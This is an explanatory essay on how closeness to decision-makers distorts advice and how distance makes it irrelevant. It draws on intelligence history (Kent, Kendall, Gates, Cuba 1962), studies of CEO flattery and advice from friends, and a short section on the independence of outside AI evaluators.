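# Closeness and detachment between decision-makers and the people who inform them

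## What is the trade-off between closeness and detachment?

Anyone whose job is to inform a decision-maker faces two conflicting demands. An intelligence analyst, a civil servant or a company director must be close enough to the decision-maker to know which questions matter and to be listened to, but detached enough to report what that person would rather not hear. Sherman Kent, an American historian and former intelligence officer, first described the problem in full in 1949. It also arises wherever one body inspects another, as when auditors examine the firms that pay them or outsiders test AI companies' models.

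In *Intelligence and Policy*, Miller (2018) recalls a case from his 25 years in the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), the US State Department's analytic office. Analysts still saw tension in the western Balkans after the fighting ended, but the Secretary of Defense had already decided to withdraw forces. Some people in the intelligence agencies insisted that analysis should not dwell on the tensions because he had made his decision. Others, whom Miller calls the more objective voices, demanded that analysts keep reporting them. In Miller's account, the pressure to play down the tensions came from inside the agencies, and he mentions no order from the Secretary.

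If one of those analysts plays down the tensions when she briefs the Secretary, he listens and withdraws the troops with his understanding of the situation unchanged. If she describes them at length, he may conclude that she opposes the withdrawal and ask someone else next time. Knowing his reasons and timetable would help her most, because she could then tell him which tensions affect which part of the plan. But she can learn those only by spending time around him and his staff, and in those conversations she also learns what he hopes is true.

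### What closeness consists of

Here, "adviser" means anyone whose task is to inform a decision-maker. An adviser is close to a decision-maker to the extent that they share a workplace, contacts, goals, money or career prospects, and detached to the extent that they do not. An adviser can be close in one of these ways and detached in another.

The most visible sign of how close analysts are to policymakers is their place in the organisation. Analysts in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) sit in on the meetings of its policy offices, but INR writes no policy and the policy offices write no intelligence analysis. Daily contact and personal ties can cross such lines in ways an organisation chart doesn't show. Jack Davis (1992) records in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* that for part of the 1950s the CIA's head of analysis and the State Department's head of policy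 planning, who had been law students together at Harvard, shared the drive to and from work.

An adviser's income and career depend on the people who pay her, promote her and can dismiss her. Shared goals are harder for outsiders to see. An adviser who wants the leader's policy to succeed, or who has come to share his view of the world, may tell him what he already thinks even without pressure.

Objectivity means reporting what the evidence supports, whatever the recipient or the party under examination wishes to hear. Detachment describes the adviser's position rather than her report, so it is at most a means to objectivity. A distant adviser can still be prejudiced, and one who works closely with a decision-maker can still be blunt. Brown (2020), in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, argues that analysts should move nearer to policy, pointing out that doctors and lawyers work closely with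 their clients and still give them bad news. But the comparison makes the analyst's position look easier than it is, because policymakers, as Miller notes, have invested their stature and political capital in the policy under discussion, while a patient's reputation doesn't depend on being well.

Access also has two senses. Access to the decision-maker means that he consults the adviser in time, trusts her and listens to her. Inside access means that an organisation lets someone see its non-public information, its systems and its staff. Working in the same building does not guarantee either kind. When Richard Holbrooke became the State Department's assistant secretary for Europe in 1994, he told Miller that he did not want streams of intelligence, only what he needed, when he needed it. Miller expected this to fail because he could not judge what Holbrooke needed without knowing what Holbrooke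 was about to do, and because policymakers also need information they do not know to ask for.

### Two ways to fail

Advice can reach and influence a leader even when it has been distorted to fit a policy or the leader's preference. In government, this distortion is usually called politicisation. It can result from pressure from above, but analysts or their managers may also guess what would be welcome and adjust the analysis to suit, as they did in the Balkan episode.

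Sound advice can also be useless if it arrives after the decision, if it answers a question nobody was asking, or if the leader never reads it.

The obvious remedy for each failure makes the other more likely. Analysts who work near a minister learn both what he is working on and what he would like to hear about it. If they move to a separate agency, they can write more freely, but they may write about questions he has already settled.

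### Kent's formula

Kent had seen policymakers take control of analysts. During the Second World War he ran a division of the Research and Analysis Branch of the Office of Strategic Services, a forerunner of the CIA, where scholars assembled background studies for military planners. In 1945 the branch, with about 1,500 people, moved to the State Department, which then divided its researchers among the regional policy offices, under the direct command of the assistant secretaries. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, published in 1949.

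Kent gave intelligence a modest job. Policymakers set the aims, draw up the plans and carry them out. Analysts keep them well informed, point to the "stubborn fact they may be neglecting" and, if asked, work through alternative courses without choosing among them. Kent did not expect the two sides to get on. He thought policymakers do not naturally trust analysts' work or their readiness to answer for it, and he joked that the Light Brigade's intelligence officer was surely high on the list of survivors at Balaclava. He also thought the relationship became less reliable as the issues became more important. Yet he held that intelligence is useless if policymakers ignore it for any reason, and that analysts cannot serve policymakers without knowing their minds and having their confidence. Sixty years later, McLaughlin (2009), in *Action Memorandum*, drew on Kent to remind a new administration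 that nothing in the intelligence business matters more than this relationship.

Kent saw several problems with putting analysts directly under policymakers. Bosses with operations to run use their analysts as extra hands, or send them trivial questions that leave no time for research, and standards slip from one regional desk to the next. He thought good administration could fix these problems at least in part, but he saw no way to stop analysis from being pulled towards what the boss hopes or fears. He had in mind the everyday "slant" or "line" of an office as well as high national policy. He argued that analysts have enough trouble getting hard questions right without also wondering which answer the boss wants.

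So he wrote that intelligence has to be "close enough to policy, plans, and operations" to get all the guidance it can, but not "so close that it loses its objectivity and integrity of judgement". He conceded that too much distance was the greater danger. But he still opposed letting the policymakers absorb the analysts, because that might prove "too heroic a cure for both disease and patient". He settled for keeping the analysts in a separate organisation and trying every known device to make each side familiar with the other.

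The formula alone gives little help, because it sets two limits without explaining how to find a position between them. Brown compares Kent's instructions to Zen koans. The compromise is more definite because it treats the dimensions of closeness differently. It keeps analysts separate from policymakers in organisation and career but close to them in daily contact. This assumes that analysis is distorted mostly by who the analyst's boss is, so analysts with a different boss can talk to policymakers all day and stay objective.

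Kent also saw that one failure can cause the other. He warned in his book that once analysts realise there is no sense in sending a policymaker anything that contradicts his preconceptions, "then intelligence is through" (quoted in a tribute by Ford, 1980, a veteran of Kent's later office at the CIA). A leader who ignores unwelcome findings gets fewer of them, so the analysis becomes distorted even though the analysts have moved no closer to the leader.

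### Kendall's objection

Willmoore Kendall reviewed Kent's book in *The Function of Intelligence* (July 1949). Kendall was a political philosopher who had briefly headed the CIA's Latin American branch and by then taught at Yale, as Kent did. He welcomed the book as material for a public debate he thought overdue, on the relation of intelligence to policy in a democracy, but he attacked its whole conception of intelligence work.

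Kendall thought that Kent and the intelligence chiefs had become obsessed with prediction. In his view, Pearl Harbor had left them ashamed of every surprise, and they treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, which they only had to read out to the planners. He contrasted absolute and contingent predictions using the example of Charles de Gaulle, who was then out of power in France. An absolute prediction would be that de Gaulle will come to power six months from today. A contingent prediction would list the factors that will determine whether and when he does, and how outsiders could influence them. A president can only prepare for the outcome if he gets the absolute prediction, but he can use the contingent one to try to change it.

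To write that second sort of forecast, an analyst has to know what her own government is able and willing to try. Kendall therefore rejected the rule that analysts study only foreign countries. *The Content of Intelligence*, a declassified CIA paper that follows the early chapters of Kent's book, states the rule explicitly, defining the subject as knowledge of other states and excluding "all knowledge of our domestic scene". Kendall mocked the idea that research must stop at the three-mile limit, the old edge of territorial waters, even when the line of inquiry leads across it. He wrote that the resulting reports never considered any American policy except the one in force, because the alternatives counted as domestic matters.

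This was a little unfair to Kent, who let analysts work through alternatives, but only when policymakers asked. Both men agreed that policymakers were not giving analysts guidance on the great decisions of foreign policy. Davis reads Kendall as believing that they never would until analysts offered them more than Kent allowed.

Kent and Kendall also disagreed about whom analysts should inform. Kendall read Kent as making analysts research assistants to career planners such as George Kennan at the State Department. Kendall wanted them to address "politically responsible laymen", meaning elected leaders, and to shape how those leaders pictured the world. Davis takes this to include leaders in Congress, because Kendall distrusted a dominant presidency.

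Kendall argues convincingly that detached analysts risk becoming irrelevant, but he says little about the risk that close ones will bend their analysis to suit decision-makers. An analyst who tells a president which factors he can influence has come close to recommending that he influence them, and then has a stake in the outcome. Even Charles Lichtenstein, who got to know Kendall while studying at Yale and was his colleague for the rest of Kendall's life, recalled telling Kent in the early 1950s that Kendall's views were irresponsible.

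Brown, a former intelligence officer, gives the defence that Kendall left out. He argues that politicisation mostly happens after a decision, when policymakers pick out the intelligence that supports what they have already chosen, so bringing analysts in at the start could reduce it. That may be true of much politicisation, but it does not cover the Balkan episode. The decision came first there too, but the people who wanted to drop the inconvenient subject worked in intelligence.

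### Kent's change of mind

Kent returned to government in 1950, and from 1952 until the end of 1967 he headed the Office of National Estimates, the part of the CIA that prepared the government's formal intelligence forecasts. There he lost faith in the half of his compromise that required analysts to know the policymaker's mind. Davis, citing a draft memoir, reports that Kent later seemed proud that he had never bothered to learn where key policymakers stood on the questions his office was estimating.

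Davis also quotes Kent as warning that analysts who "go downtown" to deal with officials will become policy advocates and start to serve power rather than truth. Davis cites an interview and Ford's tribute to Kent, but in the tribute the sentence is Ford's summary of what Kent was certain of. Ford questioned that view because he had seen years in which analysts had close ties to policymakers and still made independent judgments.

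Kent's own published work is firmer evidence. In *Estimates and Influence*, he imagined analysts with three wishes: to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good. He wrote that analysts who put influence first come to look like just another policy voice, and an unwanted one, while those who try only to know and to be credible may find that influence follows by itself. If a policymaker did set an estimate aside, Kent wanted him to be "thoroughly uncomfortable" about it, a phrase Donald Steury quotes in his introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994). Kent no longer mentions seeking guidance. Davis believes that most CIA analysts of the 1960s and 1970s shared this outlook. The agency drifted so far from policymakers that Robert Gates, its head of analysis from 1982 to 1986, set out to bring it closer to them again.

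Kent returned to both dangers in retirement, in lectures he gave to working analysts between 1971 and 1973. Davis (2003), in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, reconstructs the lectures from his pencilled notes. Kent now said that warnings fail because analysts and policymakers are too distant from each other. A warning is complete only when the policymaker hears it, believes it and acts. But analysts warn too often because they dread missing something, policymakers know this and discount what they hear, and the two sides talk too little to repair the damage. Estimates of an adversary's intentions, he said, fail because the two sides are too close in their thinking. They settle on the same view, and then neither gives new evidence enough weight.

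Kent's best example was his own worst mistake, a September 1962 estimate he was responsible for, which judged that the Soviet Union would probably not place offensive missiles in Cuba. After the missiles were discovered, Kent asked four leading experts on the Soviet Union who advised President Kennedy what they had thought beforehand, and they admitted that they had believed the estimate. Kent's analysts worked in a separate agency with headquarters across the river from Washington, but they held the same view as the president's advisers. The kind of separation Kent had designed in 1949 did not give them the detachment they needed from that shared view.

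Brown draws the opposite lesson from Cuba. He argues that Kent's office was too removed from policymaking to know how provocative the American missiles in Turkey were, and so could not imagine the Soviet response. But the four experts were close to Kennedy and made the same mistake, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's explanation.

Kendall seems not to have influenced Kent's changes of mind. Brown presents the two men as the defining voices in a postwar debate that Kent won. Davis, who had served under Kent, went through his papers and interviewed people who had known Kendall, and he found too little evidence to conclude that a debate between them took place. Kent's preface thanks Kendall and three others for reading the manuscript, and also thanks about 30 other "friends, associates, and disputants". Kent kept a torn-out copy of Kendall's review, on which he mocked Kendall's mention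 of his experience as an intelligence "official", but he didn't take the review into account in anything he wrote later. The public argument of those years was mostly about what kind of central agency to build. Davis concludes that Kendall was a lone critic, and his evidence is much better than Brown's. Kent's model therefore became the standard without anyone having tried it against Kendall's, which gives its adoption somewhat less authority.

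### Advice and examination

Kent and Kendall were both writing about two-party advice, in which an adviser informs a leader. In this arrangement, the leader who would rather not hear bad news is also the person who needs it. He can punish an adviser for bringing it by cutting her out of the next meeting, but his decisions get worse as a result. He also has years to question her and decide for himself how far to trust her.

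One reason Davis gives for keeping analysts separate from policymakers is that analysts need enough independence from the administration for Congress to trust them. Kent had paid little attention to this reason. Members of Congress are not present when analysts talk to the Secretary's staff, so they have to judge from outside whether the analysts were free to write what they thought.

In three-party examination, that outside reader is the main audience. An examiner inspects an organisation and reports on it to others, such as shareholders, a regulator or the public. An auditor is an examiner who checks an organisation's claims or conduct against a stated standard, for people who will rely on the result. In AI, an outside evaluator is a body separate from the developer that tests the developer's models or assesses its safety practices.

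The incentives change when a report is meant for a third party. A company that distorts its examiner's report deceives other people and may profit by it, whereas a leader who distorts his adviser's report deceives himself. The company also controls inside access, so the examiner depends on the goodwill of the party with the most to lose from a candid report. Examiners who come to serve the interests of the organisation they examine are said to be captured, which is roughly the equivalent of politicisation in advisers. An examiner needs to be close enough to the organisation to see what is going on, but far enough from it that readers have grounds to believe the report. Readers seldom meet the examiner, so they judge largely by what they can find out about who paid whom, and on what terms.

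Two of those terms matter especially for AI evaluators. A redaction right is the company's contractual right to remove non-public information from the evaluator's published report. Editorial independence is the evaluator's right to decide its own conclusions and publish them without the company's approval. A single contract can grant both, in which case what the evaluator can publish depends largely on what counts as non-public.

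AI evaluation can be both advice and examination at once. An evaluator whose report stays inside the company is an adviser, much like Kent's analysts. An evaluator that publishes its report is an examiner, and the same tests may help the company decide what to fix and the public decide what to believe. Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, combine the two roles most fully. Kent's compromise, a separate organisation with constant contact, fits them only in part, because his analysts needed policymakers for guidance but had their own sources on the foreign countries they wrote about. An AI evaluator can have its own organisation and payroll and still need permission for access from the company it reports on.

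## How does closeness distort what advisers report?

A manager told a chief executive that he had done a nice job of leading his company through a rough patch. The manager thought improving industry conditions could have been the main reason for the recovery, but he did not say so. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) report the conversation in *Set up for a Fall*, from their interviews with American executives. The manager did not lie, but his praise conveyed a higher opinion of the chief executive's leadership than he held.

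Advisers can distort a report by leaving something out, by choosing what to put first or by checking some findings harder than others. *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) allows for this in its definition of politicised analysis for CIA analysts, which covers both deliberate distortion for or against a policy and work so careless that it unintentionally has the same effect. Davis was writing in January 2003, while the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were arguing over Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda.

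### Pressure from above

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, distinguishes two types of politicisation in *Fixing the Facts* (2011). Politicisation is direct when leaders or their staff press analysts for particular findings, and indirect when leaders signal what they want without asking for it. He argues that leaders are most likely to do either after they have publicly committed to a contested policy, because they then need intelligence to win over critics at home.

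Policymakers can put direct pressure on analysts without giving an order. They can do so through requests that Davis considers part of their job, such as changing the question, asking analysts to re-examine their evidence and assumptions, and requesting follow-up papers. He considers these requests proper even when policymakers want support for views they already hold.

These things become a problem when a leader does them only to findings he dislikes. Suppose an analyst writes ten reports that suit him and ten that don't. He accepts the first ten and sends each of the others back three times. If there is a one-in-five chance each time that she finds a good reason to soften a report, about half of the unwelcome ones will stay as she wrote them. The leader ends up with ten firm reports that suit him and about five that don't, though she may be able to defend every change.

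Officials can also raise or lower the standard of proof. Davis describes an analyst who had reliable evidence of a development that undermined an administration's initiative. A critic replied that the evidence wouldn't win a murder conviction. But when CIA analysts doubted the Soviet role in international terrorism, their director, William Casey, told them that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

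Davis thinks policymakers often have a reasonable case. An analyst who puts the chance of something at one in four will usually move on to the next question, while an official with a policy to advance may have good reason to keep asking. Davis advises analysts to fix any real weaknesses that critics point out, so that any remaining complaint is clearly political. This is sensible advice for a single dispute, but it would not expose the leader in the example above, because each of his complaints might be fair. Someone would have to notice that he never complained about the reports he liked to see his bias.

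Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) that some of what people call politicisation results from being useful. On an important and disputed question, any relevant analysis will tend to support some policy, so opponents of that policy will find it political. Analysts who want leaders to use their work have to address the leaders' concerns and present the work in a form they can act on. Betts accepted the risks of doing this, but he did not excuse analysts who change their findings to please leaders. Davis agrees that analysts probably cannot help policymakers if they are too far away to feel the competitive pressures of policymaking.

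Fitting a report to a leader's needs differs in principle from bending it to his wishes, but both can produce the same document. If a briefing omits a subject, its reader cannot tell whether the analyst thought it irrelevant to the leader's plan or knew that the leader would rather not hear about it.

### Guessing what the leader wants

Advisers can also adjust their work without any signal from the leader, as some people in the intelligence agencies wanted to do in the Balkan episode.

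Closeness distorts what an adviser reports because the leader usually can't check her work against the truth. He compares it with what he already believes, and she knows this. Canice Prendergast's economic model of yes-men starts from this problem. If the evidence allows several readings, the adviser can choose the one the leader will like best and still defend it. Her manager may then do the same to her draft. For example, she writes that an outcome is likely, the manager changes it to "a real possibility", and his own superior moves the sentence to the second page. The leader never learns about these small edits.

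Even a leader who sincerely wants candour may not get it, because his advisers act on what they guess he wants to hear. Investigators will find no order to distort the reports. They also can't rely on complaints from inside because, as Davis notes, colleagues have often unfairly accused analysts of politicisation when they made reasonable changes in response to criticism.

### Keeping a seat at the table

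In early 1961 Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff, wrote to the president opposing the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. But he said little in the decisive meetings, and he later reproached himself for his silence. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, had taken him aside and told him to stop pressing the point because the president had made up his mind.

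If an adviser in Schlesinger's position objects and fails to change the leader's mind, she uses up some of his patience, and he may leave her out of the next discussion, where she might have done more good. Silence can therefore seem responsible as well as safe. But the same reasoning applies at the next meeting, so she may never use the influence she is protecting.

Irving Janis, a psychologist, made the Bay of Pigs a central case in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He used "groupthink" to mean that members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. Doubters keep quiet, the others take their silence for consent, and the apparent unanimity makes each doubter less sure. Some members protect the leader from contrary opinions, as Robert Kennedy did. Advisers who censor themselves know that they disagree, but in time they may come to share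 the group's view.

Later researchers criticised how Janis used his cases. He chose well-known fiascos, compared them with a few successes and knew how each had ended before he judged how well the group had deliberated. This method cannot show how often close-knit groups decide well. Laboratory experiments have given his theory mixed support and have not consistently found that cohesive groups make worse decisions. In 1998 Roderick Kramer, an organisational psychologist, re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records released after Janis wrote. He concluded that the presidents' political calculations explained more than their advisers' wish for harmony did. The Bay of Pigs landing might have gone ahead even if Schlesinger had spoken up.

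People can also share a view without any group to enforce it. McDonald and Westphal (2003), in *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, point out that friends tend to hold similar beliefs, so even a friend's honest opinion will often confirm what an executive already thinks. They cite research finding that managers in the same British industry held surprisingly similar assumptions about their business. Kent's analysts and Kennedy's Soviet experts shared their mistaken view of Cuba in this way in 1962.

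### A stake in the policy

An adviser who helps design a policy may later have to report whether it is working. If she says it is failing, she admits that her own judgment was poor. She also knows the case for the policy better than most people, which makes it easier to explain each setback as bad luck or poor execution.

Her bias may be unconscious rather than an attempt to protect her reputation. Davis warns analysts that information confirming an established judgment seems more vivid and authoritative than information contradicting it. Expertise doesn't eliminate this bias, and when something unprecedented happens, the people who know most may have the most to unlearn. Max Bazerman and other psychologists have made a similar argument about unconscious bias in auditors.

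Some evidence suggests that people become attached to policies easily. All but two of the chief executives who answered Park and colleagues' survey felt some ownership of their company's current strategy. The researchers also cite experiments in which people came to feel that they owned almost anything associated with them. If association is enough, an adviser who sat through the planning meetings might come to feel that the plan is partly hers, even if she wrote none of it. The survey did not test this because it included only chief executives.

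Davis would let analysts set out possible actions with their costs and benefits, provided that policymakers choose among them and take responsibility. This division of responsibility does little about the attachment an analyst may feel once a president has picked the option she thought of.

### Selection

A leader will also hear little dissent if he appoints, promotes and keeps advisers who already share his views, even if they all tell him exactly what they think.

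A leader may do this because he enjoys agreement or finds it easier to work with. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, give a different reason, which applies to rulers who fear betrayal. In their model, a dictator depends on a vizier whom plotters may try to win over. A competent vizier is dangerous because he is better at telling which plotters are likely to succeed.

If one plot in four would succeed, a vizier who can't tell strong plotters from weak ones has a three-in-four chance of joining a failure and suffering the ruler's revenge, so he will probably stay loyal. A more competent vizier can tell them apart, so he refuses the three weak plotters and joins the strong one. Threats of terrible punishment do not deter him much, because the ruler can carry them out only if he survives the plot. Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers, especially weak and vulnerable ones,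 hire mediocre but loyal subordinates instead of competent ones.

The ability to judge who will win is also part of what makes an adviser worth consulting. So the rulers most at risk of a coup, who most need a good judge of their enemies, are the least able to employ one.

Scott Gehlbach, a political scientist, calls Egorov and Sonin's model the first of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, later developed a model in which the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and that choice affects the dictator's chances of survival. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin described his and Egorov's model as a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is no good for precise forecasts.

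The argument also weakens outside dictatorships. A minister's adviser can leak, resign or back a rival, but she can't usually overthrow him, and he can't have her killed. Simpler kinds of selection may matter more there. When a leader removes people because he disliked their findings, as critics said happened with the dismissals of US intelligence officials in 2025, those who remain also learn what to avoid.

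The evidence that leaders favour people they know is better. In *Protecting Your Friends*, Hadlock, Huang and colleagues studied managers of company divisions. Those with connections to the chief executive were much less likely to leave the company and much more likely to be promoted. Their departures were unrelated to their divisions' performance, although these managers were relatively poor at turning round a division in serious trouble. They seemed better protected in companies with weak governance. This is evidence of favouritism, but the favoured managers may well include some who argue with the chief executive.

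### Evidence from companies

Park and colleagues studied how flattery affects the person who receives it. In January 2001 they surveyed the chief executives of 1,350 US public companies chosen at random from those with more than $100 million in sales. Their analysis covers 451 of these chief executives and 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with them.

The researchers asked the flatterers how often they had flattered their chief executive over the previous year. On average, respondents reported giving him 3.64 compliments that slightly exaggerated his insight on a strategic issue. They also reported voicing agreement with him on such an issue 3.31 times without fully sharing his opinion. The chief executives' own accounts of how often these people had complimented them closely matched the respondents' answers.

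The researchers measured overconfidence by comparing chief executives' ratings of their own strategic judgment and leadership with these colleagues' ratings of them. Chief executives who received more flattery tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.24. When their companies did badly, the overconfident ones changed strategy less over the next two years, as measured by shifts in spending, debt and the range of businesses the company was in. Across the whole sample, the correlation between flattery and strategic change was −0.29. These relationships are modest, with flattery alone accounting for about 6% of the variation in overconfidence and 8% of the variation in strategic change.

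The consequences for chief executives look larger. Park and colleagues estimate that, at companies performing at least one standard deviation below average, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery raised the likelihood of the chief executive's dismissal by 64%.

Flattered leaders heard about as much bad news as other leaders. The researchers counted how often colleagues passed on negative information about the company's performance, its competitors and how it was carrying out its strategy, and found no significant correlation with flattery. Praise seems to have made chief executives less willing to blame their own strategy for the problems people reported to them. An adviser who reports every fact can therefore still mislead a leader by adding compliments.

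To study whose advice chief executives seek, McDonald and Westphal surveyed the heads of 600 large US companies in January 1999 and received 241 usable replies. On average, these chief executives had asked executives at other companies for strategic advice about nine times in the past year. In 74% of those conversations, the other person was a friend.

Chief executives sought advice from friends more, and from others less, when their company's ratio of market value to book equity was low for its industry. On the usual reading of the study's coefficients, a one-standard-deviation fall in this ratio went with about 11% more requests to friends and 10% fewer to executives who weren't friends. The same fall went with a bigger shift towards people in the same industry, with about 31% more requests to them and 19% fewer to people in other industries.

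Chief executives who relied more on friends for advice changed their companies' strategy less over the next two years. The correlation was −0.27 for changes in the range of product markets and −0.20 for changes in geographic spread. Among companies that were already performing poorly, advice from friends was also associated with lower market value relative to book value three or four years later.

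The friends in this study worked for other companies, so the chief executive was not their boss. Their careers were separate from his, but they were close to him personally and often shared his outlook. Most of the potential flatterers in the study by Park and colleagues weren't the chief executive's subordinates either, although many hoped for favours such as his recommendation for a seat on another board. So the two studies are better evidence about friendship and ambition than about fear of losing a job.

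Neither study can establish cause and effect, because nobody assigned chief executives at random to receive flattery or consult friends. A stubborn chief executive might both prefer his friends' company and refuse to change course, even if their advice made no difference. McDonald and Westphal accounted for whom each chief executive had consulted before. Park and colleagues got much the same results when they adjusted for earlier overconfidence among the 313 chief executives for whom they had the data. These adjustments can't remove the effect of traits that nobody measured.

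McDonald and Westphal also never recorded what the friends said. Because the existing strategy then changed less, they inferred that the friends had approved of it. Park and colleagues relied on people to remember and admit to flattery, and they excluded chief executives who left within three years of the survey.

James Westphal co-wrote both studies, and they use similar survey methods, so they corroborate each other less than studies by two unconnected teams would. A later study co-authored by Yasemin Kor, summarised in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020), offers some support. It found that chief executives of companies in financial trouble consult internal advisers who are less likely to offer fresh insight. *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle* (McDonald, Khanna and Westphal, 2008) found that a company's governance affects how much its chief executive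 seeks advice outside the usual circle, and that seeking such advice is associated with better performance.

### Do trusted advisers dissent more effectively?

Some practitioners reply that leaders listen to dissent only from people they trust. A leader can dismiss an objection as ignorant or hostile more easily when it comes from a stranger than when it comes from someone who knows his reasons and shares his aims.

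*The Policymaker's Perspective* (Steinberg, 2014) argues for closeness. Steinberg had served as US deputy secretary of state and, earlier, as a senior official in the department's intelligence bureau. He wants more analysts inside policymaking units, and he wants analysts present when officials debate policy so that they can correct factual errors and question assumptions. But he adds that leaders must not put these analysts through the loyalty tests they apply to political appointees, or punish or ignore them for raising inconvenient truths. His proposal therefore depends on leaders giving up much of their power to pressure and select advisers, and the leaders most willing to do that probably need the proposal least.

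Robert Kennedy's record fits this reading. In 1961 he told Schlesinger to stop objecting. During the missile crisis the following year, according to Janis, the president asked him and one other person to challenge the group's thinking, and he did so forcefully. He was equally close to the president in both years, but in 1962 the president wanted to hear objections.

The company evidence supports part of the reply, since it suggests that trust may well reduce the need to please. Park and colleagues found that chief executives with more friends among the people around them did not receive significantly more flattery, and the estimate was slightly negative. They also cite earlier evidence that executives have less reason to flatter powerful people who are already their friends.

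But an adviser who feels free to disagree will still raise no objection if she shares the leader's view. McDonald and Westphal found less strategic change among chief executives who consulted friends, and this may be because the friends saw things the same way, even if they were candid. They also found more change among chief executives who sought advice from executives who were not friends. This suggests that leaders do not listen only to people they trust, though the chief executives who sought such advice may already have been readier to change. McDonald and Westphal did not compare how leaders respond when a friend and an acquaintance raise the same objection.

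## How does distance leave advice unheard or irrelevant?

An adviser who works far from a leader can write what she believes, but she often has to guess what he needs to know. Kent raised this problem in a 1948 letter to the director of the CIA, which had been created the year before. He warned that the agency's analysts had no policymakers of their own to serve and would probably suffer from "a want of close, confidential, and friendly guidance" (quoted in Kerbel and Olcott, *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers*, 2010). He proposed sending one of them to the staff discussions of the National Security Council, in which the president and his senior officials consider foreign and defence policy. The analyst would learn exactly what policymakers wanted, and the policymakers would learn what the analysts could do and might then ask for something different.

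### Missing the decision

Under President Eisenhower, in the 1950s, analysts had less guessing to do. The NSC met on a regular schedule, and its briefing books usually took account of the national intelligence estimates, the formal forecasts that Kent's office prepared. Davis explains that officials therefore had good reason to find out what would be in an estimate and to share what they knew with the analysts. If the council was going to discuss Iran in three weeks, an analyst knew the question and the deadline, even if she had never met anyone who would attend.

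President Kennedy preferred improvised meetings, and analysts often missed the decision. Ray Cline, who headed the CIA's analysis for part of the 1960s, compared policymaking under Eisenhower to American football, where analysts got a play in each huddle, and policymaking under Kennedy to basketball, where the players were constantly moving. Davis heard him say this at a staff meeting in 1963, though Cline later remembered the point but not the metaphor.

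Reports often arrive late because the analyst did not know the question was coming. Suppose an estimate takes six weeks to write and clear with other agencies, but the president decides within a week of the question coming up. The analyst can finish in time only if she started before anyone asked.

Robert Gates saw the effects of this distance from inside the White House, as a CIA officer on the NSC staff under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter. In *An Opportunity Unfulfilled*, a secret article for the CIA's journal, Gates (1980) told his colleagues that the White House had ignored all but two or three of their recent estimates. He said the estimates were usually too late, too formal and too equivocal, and that a delay of a day or two could make a vital contribution irrelevant. He also thought it worse than useless to ask NSC staff every few months what they would need, because they answered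 off the top of their heads or asked for something related to the work they had just finished. He believed analysts could learn what was coming only through daily contact.

Analysts who lack guidance tend to cover everything. Kerbel and Olcott cite a 1966 study by the CIA's inspector general, which found that nobody had defined what the government needed from intelligence, so the agencies collected almost everything "just in case". Ten years later, the Senate's Church Committee found that senior officials rarely, if ever, went through reports with analysts and explained how to improve them.

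Without such comments, analysts may not notice that nobody is using their work. People at the White House had a saying that the absence of criticism was praise, and Gates thought it tempted analysts to take silence as a sign of satisfaction.

The CIA moved from central Washington to suburban Virginia in the early 1960s, and Davis believes this put psychological as well as social distance between analysts and policymakers. Over the next two decades, he writes, the analysts became more specialised, more introverted and more self-satisfied. Most expected good work to win attention without guidance from policymakers. The move came at about the same time as Kennedy's change of style, so it is hard to say how much of the drift the move caused.

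### Warnings that nobody acts on

Kent counted a warning as complete only when the recipient heard it, believed it and acted, even if only by calling colleagues together to discuss the threat. In notes for his 1967 farewell speech, which Davis found among his papers, he wrote that a warning fails if the policymaker believes it but doesn't really absorb it. In his lectures he had in mind warnings of events such as coups, economic crises and wars between friendly states. He left out warnings of a Soviet attack on the United States, which had their own full-time system.

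A warning makes much less work for the analyst than for the recipient. She writes a few paragraphs, but he has to start contingency planning, and Kent reckoned that even a minor crisis in a small country might occupy 100 officers.

So the adviser and the official will want warnings issued at different levels of risk. Suppose she warns him whenever she sees a one-in-five chance of a coup. Even if her odds are exactly right, four of every five warnings will be false alarms. An official who knows her well can ask how sure she is and prepare accordingly, but one who knows her only from her reports sees a run of false alarms and starts to ignore her warnings.

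An analyst could jolt a policymaker by claiming more than her evidence supports, but Kent considered this dishonest and imprudent, and said analysts seldom did it. He thought analysts already hurt by a false alarm could lose their credibility for good if they then failed to warn of something real. He suggested that analysts take care not to overload policymakers, that policymakers try not to become too hardened and, "above all", that the two sides talk more.

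Davis goes further and suggests that policymakers should help analysts choose which dangers to watch and which signs should trigger a warning. Policymakers would then have a stake in the warning and trust it more. But an official with a policy to protect would also help decide what counts as a sign that the policy is failing.

### Not knowing what one's own government is doing

Suppose a country moves troops to its border. An analyst who follows only foreign events may think it is preparing to attack its neighbour. If her own government is secretly arming rebels on the other side of that border, the troops may be there to stop them, but she can't consider this explanation unless someone tells her about the rebels. Brown explains the Cuban mistake in a similar way, arguing that Kent's analysts did not grasp how provocative the American missiles in Turkey were.

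The CIA deliberately kept some of this knowledge from its analysts. *The CIA and American Foreign Policy* (Gates, 1987) responds to the suspicion that analysts slanted their reports to support the agency's covert operations. Gates argued that nobody writing the analysis felt bound to defend the operations, because a separate part of the agency ran them and few analysts below the senior level were involved. This separation is a good safeguard against bias, but it presumably also left many analysts unaware of operations that could explain the events they were studying.

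Officials can also keep their intentions from analysts. Gates writes that they sometimes withheld information to influence a report, and Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, accepts that on complex issues analysts are not fully informed about US intentions.

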